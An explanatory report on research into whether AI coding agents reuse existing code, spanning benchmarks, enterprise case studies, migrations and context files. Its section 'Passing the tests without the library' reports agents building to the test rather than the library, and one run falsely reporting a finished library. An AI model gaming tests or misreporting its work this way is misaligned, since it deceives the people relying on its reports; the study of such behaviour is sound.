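Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, built a benchmark called RepoReuse to measure how often agents build on existing code. It has 75 chains of five tasks in five mature public Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each task, the agent adds a new file, usually with three functions. The file stays in the repository, so in later tasks the agent can build on its own earlier code as well as the library's.

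GPT-5.6 Sol creates the tasks automatically. It follows the calls between internal functions and picks a group that could serve a common purpose. It then writes a task description that never names these functions, a reference solution that calls them, and tests whose expected results come from running that solution. The existing functions that the solution calls are the targets. From the second turn on, there are on average 1.9 targets in the original library and 2.4 among the functions the agent wrote earlier.

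Every turn starts a new session with no memory of the previous one. The task description lists the agent's earlier functions, explains what each does and how to call it, and encourages the agent to reuse them. For the library's own functions, the agent gets only a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules where that makes sense.

Ma, Wang and colleagues calculate two rates for each turn, separately for library targets and for the agent's own:

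reuse rate = targets that the new code calls ÷ all targets

recall = targets whose source code the agent reads during the turn ÷ all targets

Reading a single line of a function is enough for it to count as read. A target counts as re-implemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. This rule ignores Python's built-in functions and applies only to targets that call at least three others. A third measure then covers all chains:

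duplicated-chain rate at turn t = chains with a re-implemented target by turn t ÷ all chains

In a turn with four targets, A and B might come from the library, and C and D from the agent's earlier work. If the agent reads A, C and D, and its new code calls only A and C, the reuse rate is 1/2 for both the library and the agent's own functions. Recall is 1/2 for the library, because the agent never found B, and 2/2 for its own functions, because it read D even though it did not use it. If D calls five functions and the new code calls four of them, D counts as re-implemented, and the chain counts as duplicated from this turn on. If one of four chains becomes duplicated in turn 1 and another in turn 3, the duplicated-chain rate is 25% in turns 1 and 2, and 50% from turn 3.

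### What the agents read and what they used

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses. One was mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The other was OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. These are the averages over the eight combinations, or 3,000 turns in all:

| | First turn | Fifth turn |
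|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Over the same turns, the share of tests passed barely changed. The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, still missed 24.3% of the library targets and 13.6% of its own earlier functions. Qwen3.7-plus missed about half of the library targets and a third of its own earlier functions.

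Although agents read much less, their use of library functions dropped by only three points. In the fifth turn, they called 61.2% of the library targets but read only 35.4%, so they must have called at least 25.8% without reading them in that turn. Ma, Wang and colleagues think the agents had probably seen these calls in their own earlier code. Reading less may therefore have been partly efficient, although an agent that stops exploring the codebase will not discover functions it has never used.

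Agents sometimes failed to use an existing function because they never found it, and sometimes found it but wrote their own version anyway. In the first turn, they left 35.5% of the library targets unused but had failed to read only 16.4%, so they must have read more than half of the ones they didn't use. Finding the code was rarely the problem with functions the agents had written earlier. In every combination, they read at least 98.9% of these functions but reused between 67% and 86% on average.

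In one seaborn chain, for example, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups` in the fourth turn. This function subtracts each group's average from its values. The next task was to summarise values centred this way, and its description listed the function. The agent read the function's source code in full, but then rewrote the grouping and centring from scratch. Its file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution.

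Agents may sometimes have been right not to reuse their own work. Depending on the combination, they passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, and faulty files stayed in the repository, so an agent that noticed a mistake in an old function had good reason to avoid it. The agents were also told not to modify existing files, so when a function almost fit, they could only call it as it was or write another. A developer would often adapt the function or move the shared part into a new one.

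The rise in duplicated chains is also less dramatic than it looks. A chain that has become duplicated stays so, which means that the rate can only go up. If 13.8% of the remaining chains became duplicated in every turn, the rate after five turns would be

1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%

which is slightly above the 50.8% that Ma, Wang and colleagues measured. So the figures fit a steady rate of duplication, and the evidence that agents get worse as a project grows comes mainly from the falling reuse of their own functions. A steady rate is bad enough for a real project, of course, because it has far more than five changes.

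### What happens when agents are told more or less

To see whether information about earlier work would help, Ma, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode with three versions of the task description. One left out the agent's earlier functions, one listed them as before, and one included their complete source code. The repository contained the files in all three cases.

| Description of earlier work | Own functions reused | Chains duplicated by turn 5 | Turns with all tests passed |
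|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| List of functions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

Giving agents the list of functions more than doubled reuse, while giving them the complete source code did not increase it. Only the list came with an explicit encouragement to reuse the functions, so that encouragement, rather than the list's brevity, may account for some or all of the difference.

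With the list, however, the agent opened about 14 files per turn instead of about 28, and used 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. It seems to have relied on the list and looked less for anything the list left out. A team that writes a context file for its agents could have the same problem.

### How far these results carry over

RepoReuse covers only five libraries, and a model generated the tasks to depend on little-known internal functions, so everyday work may offer fewer opportunities for this kind of reuse. The libraries are public, so parts of them may have been in the models' training data, which would make reuse easier than in a private system. The benchmark also treats a single reference solution as the right one, so an agent that solves the task by calling a different existing function gets no credit for it, even if a maintainer would prefer that solution.

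A more serious gap is that no people did the tasks, so it is unclear whether a reuse rate of 60% is poor. An experienced developer who was new to seaborn might also overlook many of its internal functions.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) partially compares agents with people, using 617 pull requests from crewAI, a Python project in which both make many changes. The researchers used a model to represent what each function does as a list of numbers, so they could calculate how similar two functions were even if their wording differed. For each pull request, they recorded the closest match between a new function and an existing one. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

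That suggests agents duplicate more code, but the score takes the highest similarity among all new functions, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of task, and crewAI is a single project. Across a larger set of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests expressed less anger and disgust than their comments on people's. They suspect that reviewers check whether the code works and don't notice the duplication.

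Reviewers sometimes point contributors to existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named something in the repository outside the change, such as a function the project would normally use. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of a comment containing such a reference rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

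This fits the idea that large codebases contain more that a contributor can overlook. But Farrag found a similar pattern in people's pull requests in the same repositories, and no robust difference between agents and people. Many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who often work in the repository, and these developers may have corrected the agent before anyone else saw the code. Comments also show only what reviewers noticed, so Farrag's result and Huang's could both be right if agents duplicate more but reviewers overlook it.

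### Stronger models and better-known libraries

RepoReuse left out the strongest models of its time, but *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included some of them in a related test. Its 242 programming problems come with mature public libraries, such as clap, which handles command-line options in Rust programs. The researchers compared each agent's program with a compact solution that library experts had developed using the same library. The agents wrote new programs, so the test covers how they use a library but not how they change an existing system.

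Three smaller models passed about the same share of the tests with the libraries (85.4%) as without them (86.4%), but their code was larger and more complex without them. Its size and complexity were very roughly 1.6 times those of the experts' solutions with a library and more than twice without one. The agents used the libraries, but they still wrote a good deal of code for things the libraries could already do.

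GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the three. When its instructions were only to use the library and write little code, it never opened the library's files in 24% of attempts. It searched for function names it guessed would exist, so it missed other features. With more detailed instructions, the share of relevant library features it never saw fell from 36% to 5%. Searching this way would probably do more damage in a company's private code, where a model has no function names from training to search for.

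More capable models used the libraries more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of eight models, with 66.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines correctness and simplicity. A score of 100 would mean passing every test with code as simple as the experts'. Better models reduce the problem but had not removed it by September 2026.

The existing code can also be at fault. Orlanski and colleagues had agents write libraries for other agents to use, and examined 810 programs that were longer than the experts' solutions and failed some tests. They attributed 64% of the cases of excess code to library functions that were too rigid or took too much code to use, and only 14% to missing features. An old system full of awkward functions gives an agent similar reasons to write new code, as it would a person.

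### Passing the tests without the library

Agents sometimes ignore a library even when the user asked them to build it. In *Building to the Test*, a study at Microsoft, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had Copilot's command-line agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web application framework. A table can only be tested when a program displays it, so the 222 tests operated a small demonstration program that was supposed to call the library.

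In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked but could not read them. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 tests passed. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

In seven of the twelve, however, the demonstration program did at least some of the work itself, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version was unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's functions and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. In a Claude run where the demonstration program did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. Another GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, but ended with a message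 that a set of reusable table parts was finished.

The study had only 18 runs and one task, so it can't show how common this is. It also tested a new project, where the agents started without any code and neglected a library they were supposed to write themselves. But the same thing could easily happen in an existing codebase. A test that checks only the amount in a refund email passes whether or not the agent used the shared rounding function, so an agent that works until the tests pass has no further reason to use it. A team that wants the shared function used has to check for the call itself, for instance with a rule that rejects new rounding code anywhere else.

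### Fifteen private systems

None of these studies used what people usually call legacy systems, but the Romanian company DesignVerse did in a report it published on November 24, 2026. According to *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026), the company tested agents on 15 private codebases from aviation, banking, defence, software services and consultancy. Each was 15 to 20 years old and had more than a million lines of code and a team of about 20 engineers. Most used Ada, C++ or COBOL.

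DesignVerse ran two widely used coding agents, which it did not name, in their standard setup with access to the whole repository but no custom rules or extra information about the company. A task counted as failed if the agent invented an interface or library, or chose a public one where an internal one existed. The two agents used the organisation's own components 55% to 59% of the time. DesignVerse's product, which retrieves relevant code and business documents before each call to its model, did so 92% of the time.

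The gap of about 35 points looks like the benefit of giving an agent more context, but DesignVerse's product also runs on a different model. Andrei Manolache, the company's chief executive, told Constantin that the test did not compare the same model with and without context. Let V₁ be the result of the vendor's system with context, V₀ its result without context, and S₀ the result of the standard agents without context. Then

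V₁ − S₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₀ − S₀)

Only V₁ − V₀ is the effect of context. The rest of the 35-point gap comes from differences in the model and the software around it. For example, if the vendor's system had scored 75% without context, context would account for 17 points and the other differences for 18. DesignVerse's figures don't include V₀, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to context. They also don't show how well the standard agents would do with the same documents, which a company already using one of those agents would want to know.

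The company that ran the comparison sells the system that won. Its other headline result is that its system gave the same answer to a repeated task 97% of the time, compared with 61% to 69% for the standard agents. This measures consistency, not quality, because a system that always made the same mistake would score 100%.

The figure for the standard agents is more useful than the gap, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's model. It suggests that agents with full access to an old system still overlook or replace its internal components in about four tasks out of ten. Agents in RepoReuse missed 40% of library targets on average, but the two studies count different things, so the similar figures don't confirm each other. DesignVerse also had an interest in a low figure for the standard agents, so an independent test on similar systems would be much stronger evidence.

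### Libraries and languages that models have never seen

An agent that finds the right internal function may still not know how to use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested this with two recent public libraries that the models were unlikely to know from training. They gave each model exact descriptions of every function a task required, so it didn't have to search for them. On tasks with one of the libraries, numba-cuda, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39% at the first attempt with the descriptions and 30% without them.

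In one failed task, a model had to multiply the values in an array. The description said that at least one input had to be in the library's own format, but the model didn't convert the data, even though it had the function to do so. *Learning from Execution* (2026) likewise found that looking up documentation helps models choose the right functions much more than it helps them use those functions correctly. Models could also solve some tasks in Zhang's test without the library by writing equivalent code, which is why they sometimes succeeded without the descriptions.

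These results probably exaggerate the difficulty for current agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and wrote their code without running it. The missing conversion causes an error message that states what is wrong, so an agent that runs its code could correct the mistake. Errors that produce no message are harder to catch. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026), a paper from the software company SAP, points out that the behaviour of private software may become clear only through debugging and past failures. SAP is building a shared memory of such lessons for its agents, but has not yet measured whether it improves their work.

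Some companies also have their own programming languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) calls languages outside a model's training data "no-resource" languages, and uses two recent public ones, Gleam and MoonBit, as examples. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tests AgentScript, a language in commercial use that developers use to define chatbots on Salesforce's business software. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from real development work. Each program must compile, meaning the system accepts it as valid code, and then behave correctly in simulated conversations.

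Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 100 tasks when it had to answer in one go, the most of the five models tested this way. It solved 33 as an agent that could compile, run and correct its programs. One set of instructions about the language lowered the result to 14, and a rewritten version raised it to 37. With the rewritten version, 98% of the programs compiled, so most of the remaining failures were programs that compiled but did the wrong thing. In a business system, these failures are more dangerous than compile errors because they produce no error message.

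The results also varied by type of task, with higher scores on existing programs than on new ones, the opposite of the usual claim about greenfield and brownfield work. Answering in one go, Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of the 30 tasks that required writing a new program, 22.5% of those that required repairing a broken one, and 53.3% of those that required improving a working one. Repairs and improvements need smaller changes, which must explain part of the difference. But an existing program also shows how the language works, which helps when the model has never seen that language.

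## An enterprise case, and ways to give agents the knowledge they lack

If agents overlook a company's own code and rules, someone has to supply that knowledge. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer did this for several agents at Itaú Unibanco, one of the largest private banks in Latin America.

### One engineer and four agents

The project was a digital signature platform for people without an account at the bank. It consists of four services and a user interface, and it went live in October 2025. The bank had planned for four people to build it over six three-week sprints, but one engineer finished it in three sprints. The engineer had more than eight years of experience, including four with the bank's own technology and business.

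Vilas Boas and colleagues call the project brownfield because the platform had to connect to legacy systems and comply with banking rules. But much of the code was new. The engineer spent most of the first sprint creating repositories and infrastructure, and wrote more of the code that connects to legacy systems in the two later sprints. The results therefore reflect building new services that connect to old systems more than changing the old systems themselves.

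The work went through five stages:

1. An agent on StackSpot, the bank's internal AI platform, broke each feature into small requirements. It had background documents on digital signatures and on the interface of the outside company that provides them.
2. Devin, a coding agent, read the project's nine repositories and drafted a detailed specification.
3. For core code, such as business rules and anything users see, the engineer worked with GitHub Copilot and compared each result with the specification.
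4. Devin wrote the rest on its own, including infrastructure and connections to other systems.
5. Automatic checks blocked any feature with a failing test or less than 90% test coverage, and a person then tested the feature and approved its release.

A specification stated the task and its limits, the files to change, the tests that had to pass, and the actions the agent must not take. For the old payment system in the earlier example, those forbidden actions would include resending charges.

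### What the bank's figures compare

The engineer delivered all five planned features and accepted 90% of the AI-written code at first review without changing its structure. Final testing found one bug, and none turned up after release. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank requires them to pass before it releases a feature.

The main claim is that the project took half the time and cost over 85% less, counting the cost of the AI tools. The table compares the result with the plan and with the team's earlier pace. The engineer-weeks follow from the paper's team sizes and sprint lengths.

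| | Engineers | Sprints | Engineer-weeks | Staffing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 4 | 6 | 72 | R$492,000 |
| Team's earlier pace | 4 | 4–5 | 48–60 | – |
| One engineer with agents | 1 | 3 | 9 | R$60,000 |

The 50% saving in time is relative to the plan. At the same team's previous pace of four or five features in four sprints, five features would have taken four to five sprints, and the project took 25% to 40% less time than that. The saving in labour is still large, at 81% to 85%.

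Another figure is unusable because the paper reports it inconsistently. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that the effort per "complexity point", the bank's unit for task size, fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 hours. They call this a 51% reduction, but it would be 75%. Elsewhere in the paper, 2.20 is the number of points completed per hour, which is about 0.45 hours per point and would make the reduction 95%. The points are also a questionable unit, because an AI system assigns them from task descriptions that an agent had helped to write.

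A bigger problem is that the bank introduced the agents and cut the team to one person at the same time. Vilas Boas and colleagues think much of the time saving came from fewer meetings and handovers between specialists rather than faster coding. A single engineer without AI would also have avoided many of these, and nobody knows how long that engineer would have taken.

The engineer co-wrote the paper, and most of the other authors work for the bank or its partners in the research. They chose their measures in advance, and the bank's managers used the same numbers, but no outsider checked them. A single success can show that such an arrangement is possible, but not how often it would fail. Even the people involved don't recommend it as a standard model, because the project depends entirely on one person. They would prefer two engineers and a part-time product specialist, but haven't tried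 this.

The mistakes are more informative than the savings. When a specification left out how a legacy system behaved, the agents wrote code that conflicted with that behaviour, and fixing the code took more work than writing a fuller specification would have. Specifications most often had these gaps because the legacy behaviour was undocumented. The engineer could recognise the mistakes because of years of experience at the bank.

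### What other practitioners report

Chen and colleagues also interviewed 11 people at BNY Mellon. Those who talked about improving existing code said that most of the work was finding out what to change, and that the change itself might be only a few lines. One manager estimated that reading code took 70–80% of the time and writing it took 10–20%. By that estimate, a tool that doubles the speed of writing would save only 5–10% of the total time. But one developer said that a day's work writing tests now took an hour. The interviews covered only Copilot, and agents that search a repository may help more with finding out what to change.

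For *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025. Forty-four reported that AI had raised their productivity by at least 25%. The paper counts the other 13 as having little or no gain. Those 13 said the tools could write routine code but not custom or complex logic, and that the code contained errors or ignored the codebase's usual practices. They also said that writing a sufficiently detailed prompt was no easier than writing the code. A few used programming languages or editors that the assistant didn't support.

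The number 13 is doubtful. A chart in the paper gives the 44 as 97.8% of those who answered the question, which means 45 people answered and up to 12 of the 13 may have skipped it. The survey also doesn't separate new projects from existing ones, but the complaint about prompts applies especially to existing systems, because a developer has to explain more about them.

In October 2026, InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covered a survey on complex codebases by the research firm Coleman Parkes. The survey found that agents had sped up writing code, and that debugging, understanding and maintaining code had become the main bottleneck. Undo, the company that commissioned the survey, sells tools that record a running program so that engineers can replay a failure, as Deslandes (2026) explains in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*.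 Undo therefore benefits if companies see debugging as their main problem.

The finding is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily mean that debugging has become harder. If writing code takes 2 hours of a 10-hour task and AI halves that time, everything else still takes 8 hours but grows from 80% to 89% of the total.

### Remedies, applied to the payment retry

An agent had to add a retry for failed requests in the old payment system, but nobody had documented that the payment company's old interface ignores idempotency keys. Each of the following remedies would change that task differently.

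A context file is the simplest way to give an agent knowledge it lacks. The harness adds the file's text to the prompt in every session, so it would be enough to include one line telling the agent never to resend a charge before checking whether the first one went through. Osmani advises teams to write down only what an agent can't work out from the code, such as business rules, outside constraints, and the reasons for odd-looking decisions. By that standard, the file should include the rule about charges but not a list of the repository's folders.

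An agent may still ignore the line, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a context file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it. So the team could add an automatic check that rejects any change that turns on the retry option for payments. A tool called ContextCov turns written rules into such checks. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

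A shared memory collects lessons from many developers. In the SAP system Dhanyamraju and Raghav describe, the assistant writes what it learned into a notes file. When the assistant finishes a task, a script checks the file for changes and asks the developer for permission to submit them. Other agents then rewrite the lesson as a question and answer, check it for secrets and unsafe code, and remove duplicates. If a colleague's agent had fixed a double charge, the agent adding the retry could search the memory and find the answer to "Can I turn on automatic retries for payments?"

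By July 22, 2026, SAP's system had turned 900 submitted lessons into 1,144 memories, but nobody has yet measured whether they help. A wrong memory could spread to many agents before anyone corrects it. Users and agents can vote on each memory, and the votes enter its trust score through the term

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where v is the number of votes, R the share of positive ones, C the share the system expects in advance, and m the weight it gives to that expectation. Suppose C is 0.5 and m is 10. A single negative vote lowers B from 0.5 only to 0.45, and even ten negative votes leave it at 0.25. This protects good memories from one careless vote, but it also keeps bad ones credible for longer.

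A written record of an investigation could help even if nobody has recorded the rule. For riskier work, Osmani recommends that the agent first read without editing, then write a short memo on the relevant code, who owns it, what else uses it, its tests and history, and any open questions, with a source for each claim. Here the memo might note that the refund routine checks before it resends, and list as an open question whether the old interface recognises repeated requests. The developer could put that question to the payments team before the agent edits anything. Later agents can reuse the memo if something points them to it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a test in which agents that got no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

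A characterization test would catch the careless retry, as the earlier example showed. *Tutorial 02 Brownfield* adds a second safeguard in its example of limiting how many requests a service accepts. The agent first records the existing behaviour in tests, then adds the new feature behind a switch that is off by default. With the same approach, the team could turn on the payment retry for a few customers and turn it off if anyone is charged twice.

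The evidence for this approach comes from one trial on one old codebase. *Agentic Code Surgery for Brownfield Systems* divides a change among seven agents, which have to test existing behaviour before editing, and a person reviews each handover. The agents produced 43 new tests and raised the share of code that the tests ran from 0.85% to 16.78%. A simpler method of planning and then coding produced no new tests and introduced critical and major bugs that the seven agents avoided. The trial compared the proposal with only this one alternative, and more than 80% of the code remained untested.

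Osmani has a person divide the codebase by risk, which limits the damage when an agent lacks knowledge but doesn't supply that knowledge. In green areas, which have good tests and few connections to other code, agents can work on their own. In yellow areas, which are of mixed quality, they have to write characterization tests first. In red areas, such as payments, a person works with the agent at every step, or the agent doesn't work there at all. A yellow area can become green only once it has characterization tests and its owner has reviewed the agent's first changes.

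The same retry could then be a green task for downloading product pictures, where a repeated request does no harm, but a red task for payments. However, constant supervision uses up some of the time AI might have saved.

Itaú made a similar split between core and other code, but based it on how much business judgment a task needed. It treated connections to other systems as routine and let Devin work on them alone, even though undocumented legacy behaviour was the most common gap in the specifications. Some of these connections would probably have needed closer supervision under Osmani's criteria, which are how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone would notice it, and whether the team could undo it.

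### Tests of context files

Researchers have tested context files more than any other remedy. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agent-model combinations on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent worked with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) used 17 tasks from three repositories, running all 17 with Codex and 15 with Claude Code, several times each. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) measured speed and output length.

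| Test | Change in success rate | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | −2 points (p = 0.37) | Cost up 23% |
| Khatri, Claude Code | +2.3 points | No clear change overall |
| Khatri, Codex | −1.9 points | No clear change |
| *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* | – | Median time down 29%, output down 17% |

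None of the changes in success rate is distinguishable from chance, but the tests could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri calculates that a test of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. For the developers' files in the larger test, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point lower to 6 points higher. If one task in 20 failed without a fact found only in the file, and succeeded with it, the average success rate would rise by 5 points, which is within that interval.

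The tasks also limited how much the files could help. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write a detailed description of each task, including a precise specification, because the original descriptions were often vague. This made the grading fairer but supplied much of the information a developer would otherwise have to find. Hidden tests then checked only what the code did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's score doesn't change when it follows a naming rule or stays out of a forbidden folder.

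Agents did follow simple instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the codebase were less useful because they didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. Yet people often write them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found sections on architecture in 72.6% of 328 context files for Claude Code.

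The results on effort conflict more sharply, but a context file can both add work and save it. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents with a file ran more tests and read more code, which cost money. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file saved work by including a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes to run. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, but the suite's running time is the kind of fact that an agent can't easily learn from the code. The balance probably differs between repositories, and the studies also measured different things, money and running time, which need not change together.

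Khatri also looked at failures that came close to passing, and found that better information about the repository would not have fixed them. In one task, the agent made a poor design choice by waiting for a request to fail and then trying again, when it should have renewed the login before it expired. These were public projects with clear task descriptions, though, where missing information should be less common than in a bank.

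Incorrect context files can do harm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Codex rewrote existing code to match the rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and that the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Even a correct file may make an agent explore the codebase less, as happened in RepoReuse when agents got a list of their earlier functions.

### Committed configuration and code quality

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect on code quality rather than on single tasks. They took 509 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents and grouped them by whether they had any configuration for AI tools, such as a rules file or a coding standard. They then estimated how much each group had changed since adopting agents, relative to similar repositories that didn't use agents. The main comparison covers projects that had not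 used AI-assisted editors before.

| Change after adopting agents | No configuration | Some configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, and nested conditions, for example, raise it. It rose about half as much in the repositories with configuration as in those without, even though the former added more lines. The differences in complexity and warnings could both be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two groups' estimates as independent, gives p ≈ 0.18 for complexity and p ≈ 0.40 for warnings.

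Even if the gap is real, the study doesn't show that configuration caused it. The repositories with configuration were more popular and more active, and their teams may review code more carefully or use better models. It is similarly unclear whether good habits or clean code explain the larger gains associated with the Stanford cleanliness index. Only 3.8% of the configured repositories in the main comparison had their first configuration file before the month they adopted agents, so some teams may have added rules because quality was getting worse. That would make the files look less useful than they are.

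Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the result "hypothesis-generating". A rules file takes so little effort to write that a team might reasonably try one anyway. Researchers could test whether these files work by randomly assigning them to repositories that are about to adopt agents.

### Rules that are hard to write down

One view is that agents do worse in old systems mainly because they lack facts, which companies can supply. Itaú's experience gives this some support, since thorough specifications led to code that needed only minor corrections. The DesignVerse test also gives it some support, but the vendor's system had a different model as well as more context, so the context may not explain the whole result.

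The opposing view is that much of the important knowledge is unwritten and keeping a record of it takes a lot of work. In a set of corporate repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied, teams never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them. Some of these files may have stayed correct, but they were observed for only about 14 months, and codebases keep changing. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* uses the term "context rot" for outdated files.

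Some of the upkeep can be automated. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects a repository's rules before any task begins, looks for evidence and counterexamples in the repository, and records exceptions. But it can't verify a rule if the repository contains no evidence of it.

Which view is right depends on the rule. A rule's yearly benefit in hours is roughly

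n × q × c − u

where n is the number of changes it applies to, q the reduction in the chance of a mistake, c the hours each mistake costs, and u the hours spent writing the rule and keeping it current. Suppose agents change the payment code 20 times a year, the rule about charges lowers the chance of a double charge by 5 percentage points each time, and cleaning up takes 40 hours. With two hours of upkeep, the rule saves 38 hours a year. A naming rule that applies to 200 changes and prevents a three-minute correction in a tenth of them saves one hour, which is less than the same two hours of upkeep.

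The team can only make this calculation for rules it knows about. At Itaú, some gaps in the specifications became apparent only when an agent's code violated assumptions built into a legacy system. Recording such a lesson in a shared memory helps with later changes, but to catch the problem the first time, the team still needs a test that happens to cover the case or a person who knows the old system.

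## Migrations and rewrites, where the old program serves as the test

A migration moves existing code to a new library, tool or programming language without changing what the program does. The old program's behaviour therefore shows what the new code should do, including rules that nobody wrote down. The team can run the existing tests on the new code, or give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. The same edit also tends to recur hundreds or thousands of times, so one good set of instructions can be reused across many files. Some of the largest time savings reported for AI on existing code come from this kind of work.

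### How Google migrated its ID numbers

Google's advertising code identifies users, merchants and campaigns by number. Many of these IDs were 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out of them, so it decided to switch to 64-bit integers. But the code has more than 500 million lines and uses the IDs in tens of thousands of places. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) write in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that Google expected the work to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand.

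An earlier manual migration of a single ID took about two years, according to Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*. Their automated system ran every night and worked as follows:

1. Kythe, an index of which parts of Google's code refer to which, finds every place that uses the ID, then the places that refer to those, up to five steps away. This deliberately finds too much.
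2. Simple rules sort the places. For example, a test that uses the ID 5 needs changing because 5 fits into 32 bits. Developers look at whatever the rules can't sort.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on the company's own code, gets the whole file, the suggested lines and a short instruction in English. It makes three attempts, and the system picks one of the successful ones at random.
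4. Automatic checks reject an attempt if it changes only spacing or isn't valid code, or if the model, when asked, answers that the change was unnecessary. The system then builds the program and runs its tests.
5. A developer inspects the change, corrects it if necessary, and sends it to the owners of the code for approval.

The old tests could show that nothing had broken, but not that the migration had worked. A test with the ID 5 passes whether or not the program can handle larger numbers. The instruction to the model was therefore to put IDs above ten billion into the tests.

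Compiling the program doesn't catch every mistake either. Ziftci and colleagues give the example of a toy shop where the first bit of an ID shows whether a toy was made after 2024. When the IDs change from 32-bit to 64-bit integers, that bit moves from position 31 to position 63. Code that still checks bit 31 compiles without an error, so only a suitable test or a careful reader would catch the mistake.

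### What the 50% saving rests on

In twelve months, three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs, with 595 code changes in all.

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 214 | 36% |
| Model, then edited by a developer | 229 | 38% |
| Developer alone | 152 | 26% |

The model wrote 69% of the edits, measured in characters. Nikolov and colleagues put the figure at 80% for the ID work, but say that in most cases a person had to undo some of the model's changes.

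The three developers estimated that the total time, including review, was 50% lower than in earlier manual migrations. Nobody timed the work, though, and the share of edits doesn't measure time saved. The developers' feedback had helped shape the system, which may have made their estimate generous. The manual migrations had also relied on text searches to find the IDs, so part of the saving comes from a better index and automatic test runs, which don't need a language model.

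The estimate is still plausible. By the earlier formula, saving = p(1 − 1/s), a tool can save 50% only if the steps it speeds up took at least half the total time before. This is likely when a job consists of thousands of simple edits.

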